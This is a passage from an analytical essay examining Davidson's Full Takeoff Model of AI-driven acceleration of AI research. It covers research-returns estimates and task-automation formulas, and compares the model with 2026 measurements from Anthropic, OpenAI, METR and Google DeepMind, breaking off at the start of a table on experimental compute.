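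Eth and Davidson start with the field-by-field estimates and add one of their own for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which makes r about 4. They call this estimate especially doubtful. They then adjust for gains missing from the efficiency data. Improvements made after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing, because researchers could no longer count on having more and more computing power for their experiments.

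Davidson and Houlden went through similar steps a few months later and gave a number for each:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
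| Returns get worse by 2030 as easy gains run out (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The result is very close to the 2023 figure of 1.25 but doesn't confirm it, because the earlier figure was for training efficiency with a growing supply of chips, and the later one is for total research output with a fixed supply. They agree because several large guesses happen to cancel out. One of these, the doubling for capability, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for an r three times lower or higher than their estimate.

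### Why faster progress doesn't mean a higher r

Even if software is improving at 100% a year or more instead of 25%, r need not be several times higher than Davidson thought. It is the ratio of software growth to research growth, and research has also grown much faster than the 20% a year in the FTM.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, collected figures for OpenAI from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by about 85% a year and spending on compute by about 130%. For software efficiency, they used a rate of 110%, or threefold a year. The software rate is 4.4 times the FTM's rate before wake-up, and the staff rate is about 4.3 times the FTM's rate for research. These two errors almost cancel out in r, which is 110% divided by 85%, or 1.29.

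This estimate counts only people as input. Ho and Whitfill also count the computing that researchers use for experiments, and weight it at about two thirds based on its share of research spending. By this measure, total input grew by about 115% a year and r is 0.96. Leaving out this computing therefore makes the returns to research look higher than they are.

The rate of software progress is a much bigger source of uncertainty. With the same inputs, Ho's later best guess of tenfold a year would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0. The ends of his 80% interval, twofold and 50-fold, give 0.6 and 3.4. Researchers most want to know whether r is above 1, since above that level AI that did all its own research could keep speeding up without more chips. The data can't settle this, even with perfect figures for staff and compute.

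OpenAI's researchers also learn from universities and other companies, and a single successful company grows faster than the field as a whole, so counting everyone who contributed would probably show slower growth in research and therefore a higher r. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting published papers on language processing and deep learning. This gave a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval entirely above 1. But it misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which were inspired by work on computer vision.

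Ho and Whitfill are also uneasy about using the equation to forecast. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The FTM applies it to a period when AI could multiply the amount of research by orders of magnitude within a few years, so even an r that was correct for the past might be a poor guide. The equation has no firm limit on how much researchers can do at once, but Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could slow progress.

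The growth rate of 25% was far too low for the years since 2022, unless the standard measurements are badly wrong. The r of 1.25 is still a sensible central value, mainly because the evidence is too weak to rule out much else. Someone updating the FTM would do better to raise the growth rate of research than to multiply r by four. Either change would match recent progress, but the higher r would also make each hour of AI research produce far more progress later.

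The estimates in the table measure different things. Most measure the compute needed for training or for solving a problem, the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs, and the two broad 2025 estimates also count gains in capability. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals for the fields in the 2024 study. The range in the last row follows from Ho's 80% interval, and the researchers chose the remaining ranges.

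| Source | Year | Data | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | 2023 | ImageNet training compute, authors in computer vision | 2.5, halved to 1.25 (0.8 to 5) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | 2024 | Stockfish chess program, number of tests | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | 2024 | Computer vision, authors | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | 2024 | Reinforcement learning, authors | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
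| *Estimating Idea Production* | 2024 | Linear programming, authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | 2024 | SAT solvers, authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Forethought | 2025 | Algorithms in general, US programmers and graduates | About 4 |
| Forethought | 2025 | Judgement across fields, including capability gains | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Computer vision with five adjustments, fixed hardware | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
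| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | Language models, published papers | Above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96, calculated from their growth rates |
| Ho and Whitfill, with software progress from Epoch AI | 2026 | The same inputs, tenfold progress a year | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.4), calculated |

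## How does the model divide software research between people and AI systems?

The returns parameter describes how research improves software. The FTM also has to calculate the amount of research done each year, I, once AI systems start to contribute. Davidson treats software research as a large collection of tasks that AI takes over a few at a time, while people do the rest.

### All people or all AI

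If people do all the research, and the parallelisation penalty is left aside, the amount of research is just the number of researchers:

I = L

If AI does all of it, research is proportional to the effective compute that AI systems use for the purpose:

I = C

C is easier to understand as a number of workers, which is the available effective compute divided by the amount needed to do one researcher's job. C grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software.

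The *Takeoff speeds report* roughly estimates how much faster the all-AI case could be. Davidson starts with 20,000 good researchers who double software efficiency every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Davidson then supposes that developers train AGI with 1e32 FLOP over four months and use a tenth of the same computing power for software research. If each copy of the AGI needs 1e16 operations per second to match a researcher, they can run about 100 million copies. Davidson concludes that the first doubling would take about a month, although dividing 4 million by 100 million gives only two weeks. Both answers are probably too short because the calculation leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need.

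### Splitting the work by task

Between these extremes, AI performs a share f of the tasks. In the simplest version, Davidson multiplies together the effort that goes into each task, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. With equally important tasks, this gives:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

The formula reduces to L when f is 0 and to C when f is 1. When f is one half, I is the square root of L × C, so 1,000 people and AI labour worth 100,000 people do as much research as 10,000 people would. Davidson drops a factor that depends on f but never exceeds 2. Because the efforts on different tasks multiply, research would stop if any task got no effort. People therefore do best to spread themselves evenly over the tasks that AI can't do.

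Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating over time gives the growth rate of research:

g(I) = (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

The growth rate of total research is an average of the growth rates of human effort and effective compute, weighted by the share of tasks that people and AI systems each do. Human effort in the FTM grows at 25% a year after wake-up, and Davidson uses a rough figure of 100% a year for effective compute. At these rates, total research grows at 40% a year when AI does a fifth of the tasks and at 62.5% when it does half.

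### When does AI add more than hiring?

AI contributes f × 100% to the growth of research, which passes 25% when f reaches 0.25. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore claims that AI matters more than rising human effort once it has automated about a quarter of the tasks. The formula strictly puts the crossover at f = 0.2, where both sides contribute 20 percentage points, because growth in the number of people affects only the tasks they still do. But the simple version also ignores that unautomated tasks can hold up the rest, and this effect pushes the crossover later. Davidson's overall guess is about 35%, and in the same footnote he suggests that someone at Epoch AI check it by simulation.

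Both growth rates turned out to be too low, but the crossover depends only on their ratio, so it changes little. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, C would have grown by at least 240% a year if research compute kept pace with total spending, compared with 85% for staff. The crossover then comes at 26% instead of 20%.

A more serious problem is that the growth formula holds only while f is constant. When AI takes over new tasks, research growth gets a further boost, equal to the yearly rise in f multiplied by the natural logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is AI effort per automated task divided by human effort per remaining task. If that ratio is ten and f rises by 10 percentage points a year, the boost is 0.1 × ln(10), or 23% a year, which is nearly as much as the growth in human effort. If automation is moving quickly, AI could therefore add more to research growth than hiring does well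 before it does a quarter of the work.

### What it takes to automate a task

Automating a task in the FTM takes both a large enough training run and enough computing power to replace everybody who performs the task.

To replace everyone doing a task, AI has to match their total output. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. People who no longer write emails move on to other work, so AI has to produce more to automate the next task. If they all take up coding, AI has to replace more coders.

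The FTM also needs a training requirement for every possible share of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* derives these requirements from the effective FLOP gap. Each extra order of magnitude of training compute lets AI perform a larger number of additional tasks than the previous one did. Measured in orders of magnitude, the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% is always half the distance from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guesses put the 1% mark at about 1e30 FLOP.

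Davidson suspects that the lower stretch is at least as wide as the upper one, but such a curve often contradicts what AI could do at the time. With AGI at 1e30 FLOP and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, AI would have been able to perform 1% of tasks at 1e22 FLOP. Developers had passed that point by 2022, yet AI revenues were far below the roughly $500 billion a year that 1% of the world's cognitive work would be worth.

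The fixed proportion also has the odd effect that raising the compute estimate for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones. If the hardest tasks needed 1,000 times more training compute than Davidson thought, and the 20% mark didn't move, the upper stretch would grow to 7 orders of magnitude and the lower one to 3.5. The 1% mark would then fall from 1e30 to about 3e28, purely because of how the curve is drawn.

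The share f can also be higher in software research than in the economy as a whole. Davidson sets slightly lower training requirements for research tasks, so AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work might already do 40% of the work in AI research.

### How many workers must AI replace?

The FTM starts with 1.6 million people doing software research in 2022. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, this is 10 to 100 times too many. Davidson got the number by multiplying the world's population by 0.02%, his estimate of the share of world income spent on this research. But AI researchers earn much more than the average person and use unusually expensive equipment, so the same money pays for far fewer of them. The earlier calculation used 20,000 researchers, one-eightieth as many.

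Davidson argues that the error matters little because the limit on automation is nearly always the size of the training run. This follows from the model's other settings. After wake-up, the share of the world's computing power that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to about 10%. (The official summary gives a cap of about 20%.) Replacing each worker takes up to 1e15 operations per second for the easiest fifth of tasks and 1e17 for the hardest. This range spans two orders of magnitude, half as many as the range of training requirements, because a model that needs ten times more computing power to run typically needs a hundred times more to train.

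When AI can first perform a fifth of tasks, a four-month training run of 1e32 FLOP would use about 1e25 operations per second. A tenth of that compute could run nearly a billion AI workers at 1e15 operations per second each. Even if the number of human researchers had grown tenfold from 1.6 million by then, AI workers would outnumber them by about 60 to 1. A chip shortage could delay automation only if training AGI took very little compute, because capable AI would then arrive while there were still few chips to run it on.

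### The 60-fold advantage

Davidson also gives AGI a one-time productivity advantage over human researchers, made up of three guesses multiplied together:

| Advantage | Factor |
|---|---|
| Thinking faster | 10 |
| No sleep or leisure | 3 |
| Better motivation | 2 |
| Total | 60 |

The speed factor is ten, because thinking 1,000 times faster gives a gain of 1,000^(1−λ) and λ is two thirds. The hours factor is three, which is 24 hours a day divided by 8. This is cautious, since people also take weekends and holidays.

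The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses another advantage of AI, which is that developers could copy their best system as often as they liked. The most productive people earn more than 100 times the average, and including that factor would raise the total advantage to 6,000. Davidson leaves it out because researchers are already close to the top of the range of productivity. For ordinary goods and services, Davidson also drops the factor for speed and uses an advantage of 6, because thinking faster doesn't help much there.

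The speed factor is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.4, the value Epoch AI started from in GATE, the same reasoning gives a speed factor of 1,000^0.6, or 63, and the total advantage would be nearly 400. But a researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the true factor might be smaller than ten.

The advantage has the same effect as 60 times as much computing power for AI researchers, but how much it increases research depends on how far automation has gone. Under the simple formula, it multiplies research by 60^f, where f is the share of tasks that AI does. This factor is 2.3 when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 7.7 when it does half, and 60 only when it does all of them.

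### When the remaining tasks hold back the rest

The Cobb–Douglas formula overstates the benefit of partial automation. If AI does a fifth of the tasks and its effort increases a millionfold, the formula multiplies total research by 16, and further increases in AI effort would raise total research without limit. But even infinitely fast coding wouldn't help much if people still had to decide what to code.

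For this reason, the actual simulation uses a more general formula with "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES). The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* puts three functions of this type at the model's core, for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. For equally important tasks, with X as the effort on each one, the formula is:

I = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

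The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), sets how well extra effort on one task makes up for too little on another. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. The lower ρ is, the more the neglected tasks matter. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

Suppose, for example, that research consists of ten equally important tasks, with one unit of effort on each, and AI takes over five. The people who did those five tasks move to the others, which now get two units each. Suppose also that there is enough AI to make effort on the automated tasks practically unlimited. Raising a huge number to the power −0.5 gives almost zero, so the automated tasks add almost nothing to the average. The other five contribute half of 2^−0.5, or 0.354. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −2, gives 8. Automating half the tasks can therefore multiply research by at most eight, however many AI systems there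 are.

In general, the ceiling on the gain with ρ = −0.5 is (1−f)^−3. The floor is 1/(1−f), which applies when AI puts only as much effort into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs, so the whole gain comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks.

| Share automated (f) | Floor | Ceiling, ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
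| 75% | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The ceiling on research speed rises most steeply as the last tasks are automated. At ρ = −0.5, automating the first 20% of tasks only doubles the ceiling, while going from 90% to 99% raises it a thousandfold. When AI does every task, human work no longer limits the pace. These multipliers apply to the pace of research immediately after automation. Progress later slows again because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

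Bottlenecks also make the mistaken worker count matter less. Suppose AI has automated half the tasks and puts 100 times as much effort into each of its tasks as people put into theirs. With ρ at −0.5, automation multiplies research by 6.6. If the real workforce is 100 times smaller, the ratio of AI to human effort per task is 10,000 instead of 100, but the multiplier rises only to 7.8. Under Cobb–Douglas, the same correction would raise the multiplier from 20 to 200.

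When AI labour is this plentiful, adding still more of it hardly speeds up research. The growth comes from taking over new tasks. Near the ceiling with ρ = −0.5, research grows at approximately:

g(I) = g(L) + 3 × (yearly rise in f) ÷ (1−f)

At f = 0.25, an increase in f of 10 percentage points a year contributes 40% a year. An increase of just over 6 points would match the 25% from rising human effort. AI's contribution therefore depends more on the pace of automation than on whether f has passed 25% or 35%. If f stopped rising at 40%, AI would have sped up research by a factor of nearly five, but the growth rate would fall back towards the rate at which companies hire people.

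### How good is the evidence for ρ?

The general approach is fairly standard. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. These correspond closely to f, C and ρ in the FTM. Charles Jones, whose growth model Davidson uses, has worked on the same problem with Christopher Tonetti. They also treat tasks as complements, meaning that a shortage in one limits the value of the others, and let machines take over tasks in both ordinary production and research. They calibrate their model on about 70 years of automation in the US economy.

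That supports a negative ρ, but it doesn't establish a value of −0.5 for AI research. Davidson calls the available evidence "weakly-relevant". The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. At 90% automation, it is 1,000 if ρ is −0.5 and 100 if ρ is −1, and it approaches its lower limit of 10 as ρ falls further.

The ρ between tasks is also different from the ρ between researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the second, using the same kind of formula. Researchers might be able to move easily between tasks and still get very little done without computers to test their ideas on.

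### Is there a fixed list of tasks?

The FTM measures automation against the tasks people did in 2020, but people often take on new tasks when their old ones are automated. AI that could do everything a software researcher did in 2020 might still be unable to do the job in 2030.

Davidson thinks this objection has some force. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a task that seems new can count as a new use for an old task that AI still can't do. The formula already allows for some of this, since tasks that AI can't do become more important as AI produces more of everything else. Someone who expects many new human tasks can lower ρ to strengthen this effect and raise the training requirement for AGI to include the new tasks.

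Besides replacing people in existing ways of working, AI may make new ones possible. A lab might test 10,000 small variations of an algorithm because AI can write them all, which no human team would have tried. Davidson counts this as extra output on tasks that AI has already automated, and suggests raising ρ if the effect is large.

Each reply is reasonable by itself, but they call for opposite adjustments to the same parameter. A single number can represent only their net effect, which could easily change as automation proceeds. Davidson concedes that a fixed list of tasks is misleading and may cause other problems. The objection makes "the share of tasks AI can perform" less meaningful, which weakens any prediction that depends on reaching an exact percentage.

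A related objection is that machines have already automated most of what people did before the industrial revolution, without any explosion in growth. Davidson answers that AI could automate tasks much faster. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by at least ten, because everybody can concentrate on the remaining 10%. If this takes 300 years, output grows by about 1% a year, but if it takes ten years, output grows by more than 20% a year. Earlier automation also never reached 100%, the point at which human labor is no longer a bottleneck. I find the arithmetic convincing, but it doesn't show whether AI will automate tasks that quickly.

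Automating one step of a job also makes the neighbouring steps easier to automate, because the company has usually standardised the work around it. In the FTM, however, only the largest training run affects what AI can do, which Davidson agrees is wrong. A better version would gradually lower the training requirement for 30% automation after AI had reached 20%. Very slow takeoffs would then be less likely, because tasks would get easier over time. Very fast takeoffs would also be less likely, because in a fast one AI would have to take on the hardest tasks before anyone had reorganised the work around them. Davidson left the effect out because the training requirements are already so uncertain.

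### Automating part of a job

Dividing work into tasks makes partial automation look easier than it often is. Davidson cites 2018 research by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in very few. Employers usually had to redesign the job to benefit. A programmer who has to explain a problem to an AI system, wait for the answer and check it may save little time, even if the AI does most of the work.

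Davidson accounts for the difficulty of getting started through the one-year limit in the definition of "readily" and by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. Neither represents the time people spend supervising AI afterwards.

In the FTM, people also move to the remaining tasks immediately. This is a fair approximation when AI takes over part of everyone's job, as a coding assistant does, because the same engineers can spend more time on their other tasks. It works less well if AI replaces a whole occupation, because those workers may need retraining before they can do other useful work. Until they are retrained, the floor of 1/(1−f) is too high.

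### Separating coding from judgement

In late 2025, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published a model that treats coding separately from "research taste", the judgement researchers use to choose and interpret experiments. The FTM instead includes both in the same list of tasks and uses a single variable, f, to describe how much of the list AI can do.

In the AI Futures Project's model, coding has its own set of tasks. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and AI keeps getting more efficient at a task after first learning to do it. People and AI can also work on the same task, with their efforts added together. The default ρ between coding tasks is −2, which implies much stronger bottlenecks than Davidson's default. Unlimited AI on half the coding tasks would multiply coding labour by only 2.8, compared with 8 in the FTM (last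 column of the table above).

The stronger bottleneck doesn't necessarily slow overall progress, because it applies only within coding. Once AI can do all the coding, that limit disappears, and research depends on taste and on computing power for experiments. Separating coding from taste seems better if AI becomes good at coding before it becomes good at choosing experiments. However, forecasters then have to estimate more quantities, and taste is much harder to measure than code.

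For coding, one can reduce the dependence on ρ. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, considers a case in which AI helps researchers produce eight times as much code. METR calculates in *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* that their overall research output rises about 2.8-fold, almost regardless of how well coding substitutes for other work. (The σ in the title is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ).) This is the square root of 8, the result Cobb–Douglas gives if coding is half of the work.

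Two effects nearly cancel out. If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers with faster coding tools spend more of their time on everything else. They must therefore code more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. This frees up a lot of time, but the additional code is worth less to them. If coding can easily replace other work, both effects reverse. The result depends on starting from a known increase in output. The FTM instead calculates output from the amount of AI labour, so any error in ρ directly affects its forecast.

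## How much AI research do AI systems do now, and does it fit the model?

Nobody has measured the automated share f directly. Doing so would require a list of every task in AI research, the economic value of each one, and evidence that AI had replaced the people who used to do it. But during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, and outside evaluators estimated how much faster the work has become. In the FTM, each value of f implies a certain speed-up, so these figures and estimates allow a rough test of the model.

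### The closest measure to f

The best candidate is an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks for July from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude, Anthropic's AI, then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

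In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (level AL4) means that AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

In the FTM, AI automates a task only when it replaces everyone who does it. On a strict reading, f at Anthropic was still zero in August, which seems too low. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer needs a minute to approve what used to be an afternoon's work, AI has automated nearly all of the task. Counting everything Claude leads gives an f of 0.26, which is generous because supervision often takes longer than a minute.

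Another difference is that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, whereas the FTM weights them by economic value, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains. For example, deciding what to train next may take a few hours but matter more than weeks of debugging. Claude also rates its own contribution, which is not ideal.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

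OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the work researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's report on OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

How well AI agents perform depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs finished models.

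OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post with the same main title, explains how the company scored such tasks then. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the data, which ran to July, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

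None of these percentages measures f, mainly because researchers choose what to delegate, presumably tasks they expect an agent to manage. If they delegated 30% of their work and agents finished 46% of that, agents would be doing only 14% of the work alone. The success rate can also rise because researchers get better at choosing tasks, and OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October. It could fall while f rises if researchers started delegating harder tasks.

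The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer measure of f. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck. Code that works may also be far from finished. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real software issues, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed some of the submissions by hand, none was ready to merge.

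According to OpenAI's September post, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure in January. By August they also did much more technical support and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Support for researchers whose experiments break is perhaps the clearest case of automation in Davidson's sense. Several teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and now works on other improvements.

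The amount of AI labour is no longer small. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, or about $600,000 over a working year, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Agents can run without producing anything useful, though, and OpenAI's own researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

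### Has research become faster?

The only controlled evidence is about software developers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up, but METR considers them a very weak guide to its size. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Trials in which developers are asked to work without AI get harder to run as they come to depend on it, so better evidence from controlled trials may not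 arrive soon.

Surveys are easier to run, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust them. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. OpenAI has since asked 101 people a more concrete question about how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply research effort by about 1.7.

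The most thorough attempt to measure actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

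Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that would best test the FTM.

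Anthropic's own view was similar but more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

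Reasoning models may also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability have sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can raise scores quickly even if AI does little research. But this explains only part of METR's result, since reasoning models first appeared in 2024 and METR's baseline already includes about a year of them.

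Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview covered by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could have contributed a lot to those gains without raising the overall rate by much, for instance if other sources of progress were slowing. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measurement.

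### What the FTM would predict

Comparing these records with the FTM requires knowing how much labour AI contributes as well as which tasks it does. OpenAI's October figure is 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a researcher's, then at f = 0.35 and with Davidson's ρ of −0.5, research effort would be 2.7 times what people would manage alone. After the parallelisation penalty (λ of two thirds), software progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

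But software is only part of AI progress. It accounted for 40% of the growth in effective compute in Davidson's slide deck, and slightly under half in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. If it accounts for half, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, AI as a whole improves about 1.5 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other values of f, assuming that a benchmark index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

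| Share automated (f) | Research effort | Software progress | All AI progress | All AI progress with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 0.35 | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 4.0× | 2.5× | 1.8× | 2.5× |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR measured, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the FTM, f would have to be nearly 0.5 to produce that speed-up, or at least 0.36 even with unlimited AI labour. Both values are well above the 26% of work that Claude led in August. An f of 0.26 would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

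METR's estimate with all developers' models fits much better. Applying the same 80% to an acceleration of 1.4 leaves 1.3 for AI, which the FTM predicts at an f of 0.26. The OpenAI survey implies a slightly lower f of 0.18, based on a 1.7-fold increase in research effort. Google DeepMind's result is compatible with an f of 0.2 or less, because a 20% change in the growth of a benchmark index would be easy to miss. The result might also reflect a shortage of computing power for experiments.

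So f is most plausibly between 0.2 and 0.35 at the leading companies in autumn 2026, and most of the records fit the lower half of that range better. That is around the point where AI starts to add more to research growth than hiring does, in Davidson's account. An f of 0.5 fits METR's headline figure, but it requires AI to have automated about twice as much work as is AI-led in Anthropic's index.

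The timing fits the FTM less well. METR's 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February. Under the FTM, AI should have barely sped up the work in the first few months. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which would help explain the mismatch.

A more likely problem is that the FTM leaves out AI's contribution to tasks that people and AI do together. Suppose AI took over no tasks but halved the time people needed for half of their work. Research would go a third faster, and f would still be zero. At Anthropic, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but led only 26%, so a good part of the speed-up could come from tasks that are entirely human in the FTM. In that case, anyone who infers f from the observed speed-up will overestimate it and expect the last human bottlenecks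 to disappear sooner than they will.

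## Does the model allow for the computing power that experiments need?

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new algorithm works until they have trained a model with it. The chips they use for this, known as *experimental compute*, do a different job from the chips that run AI systems as researchers or train the final model. If experimental compute is scarce, a company with a million AI systems doing research could have most of them waiting for results.

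### What the 2023 model includes

Davidson's statements about compute's role in software research are hard to reconcile. The *Takeoff speeds report* presents software research as a combination of human and AI labour, then adds in brackets that in the simulation physical compute performs a constant fraction of the tasks. In a later footnote, he says physical capital plays an important role in hardware research but not in software research. In another footnote, on how fast software could improve after AGI, he warns that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments.

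The first two statements are compatible if "physical capital" means laboratories and equipment, as it does in Davidson's discussion of chips. The overview in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labour and effective compute as inputs to all three production functions, including the one for software. That seems to be a general template, so it doesn't show that capital matters much for software. The warning about bottlenecks is harder to reconcile with a fixed share for compute. The published model probably does have a fixed share that slows research without stopping it, since the bracketed remark is the most specific description of the software simulation.

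How much a fixed compute share slows research depends on the formula that combines compute and labour. Suppose compute accounts for 30% of software research, the same share Davidson gives to physical capital in hardware research, and AI increases labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. If the two inputs multiply together, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, research rises 126-fold. If they combine with a substitution parameter of −0.5, Davidson's value for research tasks, research rises less than tenfold, and no amount of extra labour can raise it more than about elevenfold.

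### Why a shortage of chips could cap research

The usual formula for this problem has the same structure as the one for tasks. With E for experimental compute and L for the combined labour of people and AI, it is:

I = [γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of compute, and ρ now applies to labour and experiments instead of to different tasks.

The table gives the amount of research when E is fixed and γ is one half, with research at the start set to 1.

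| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
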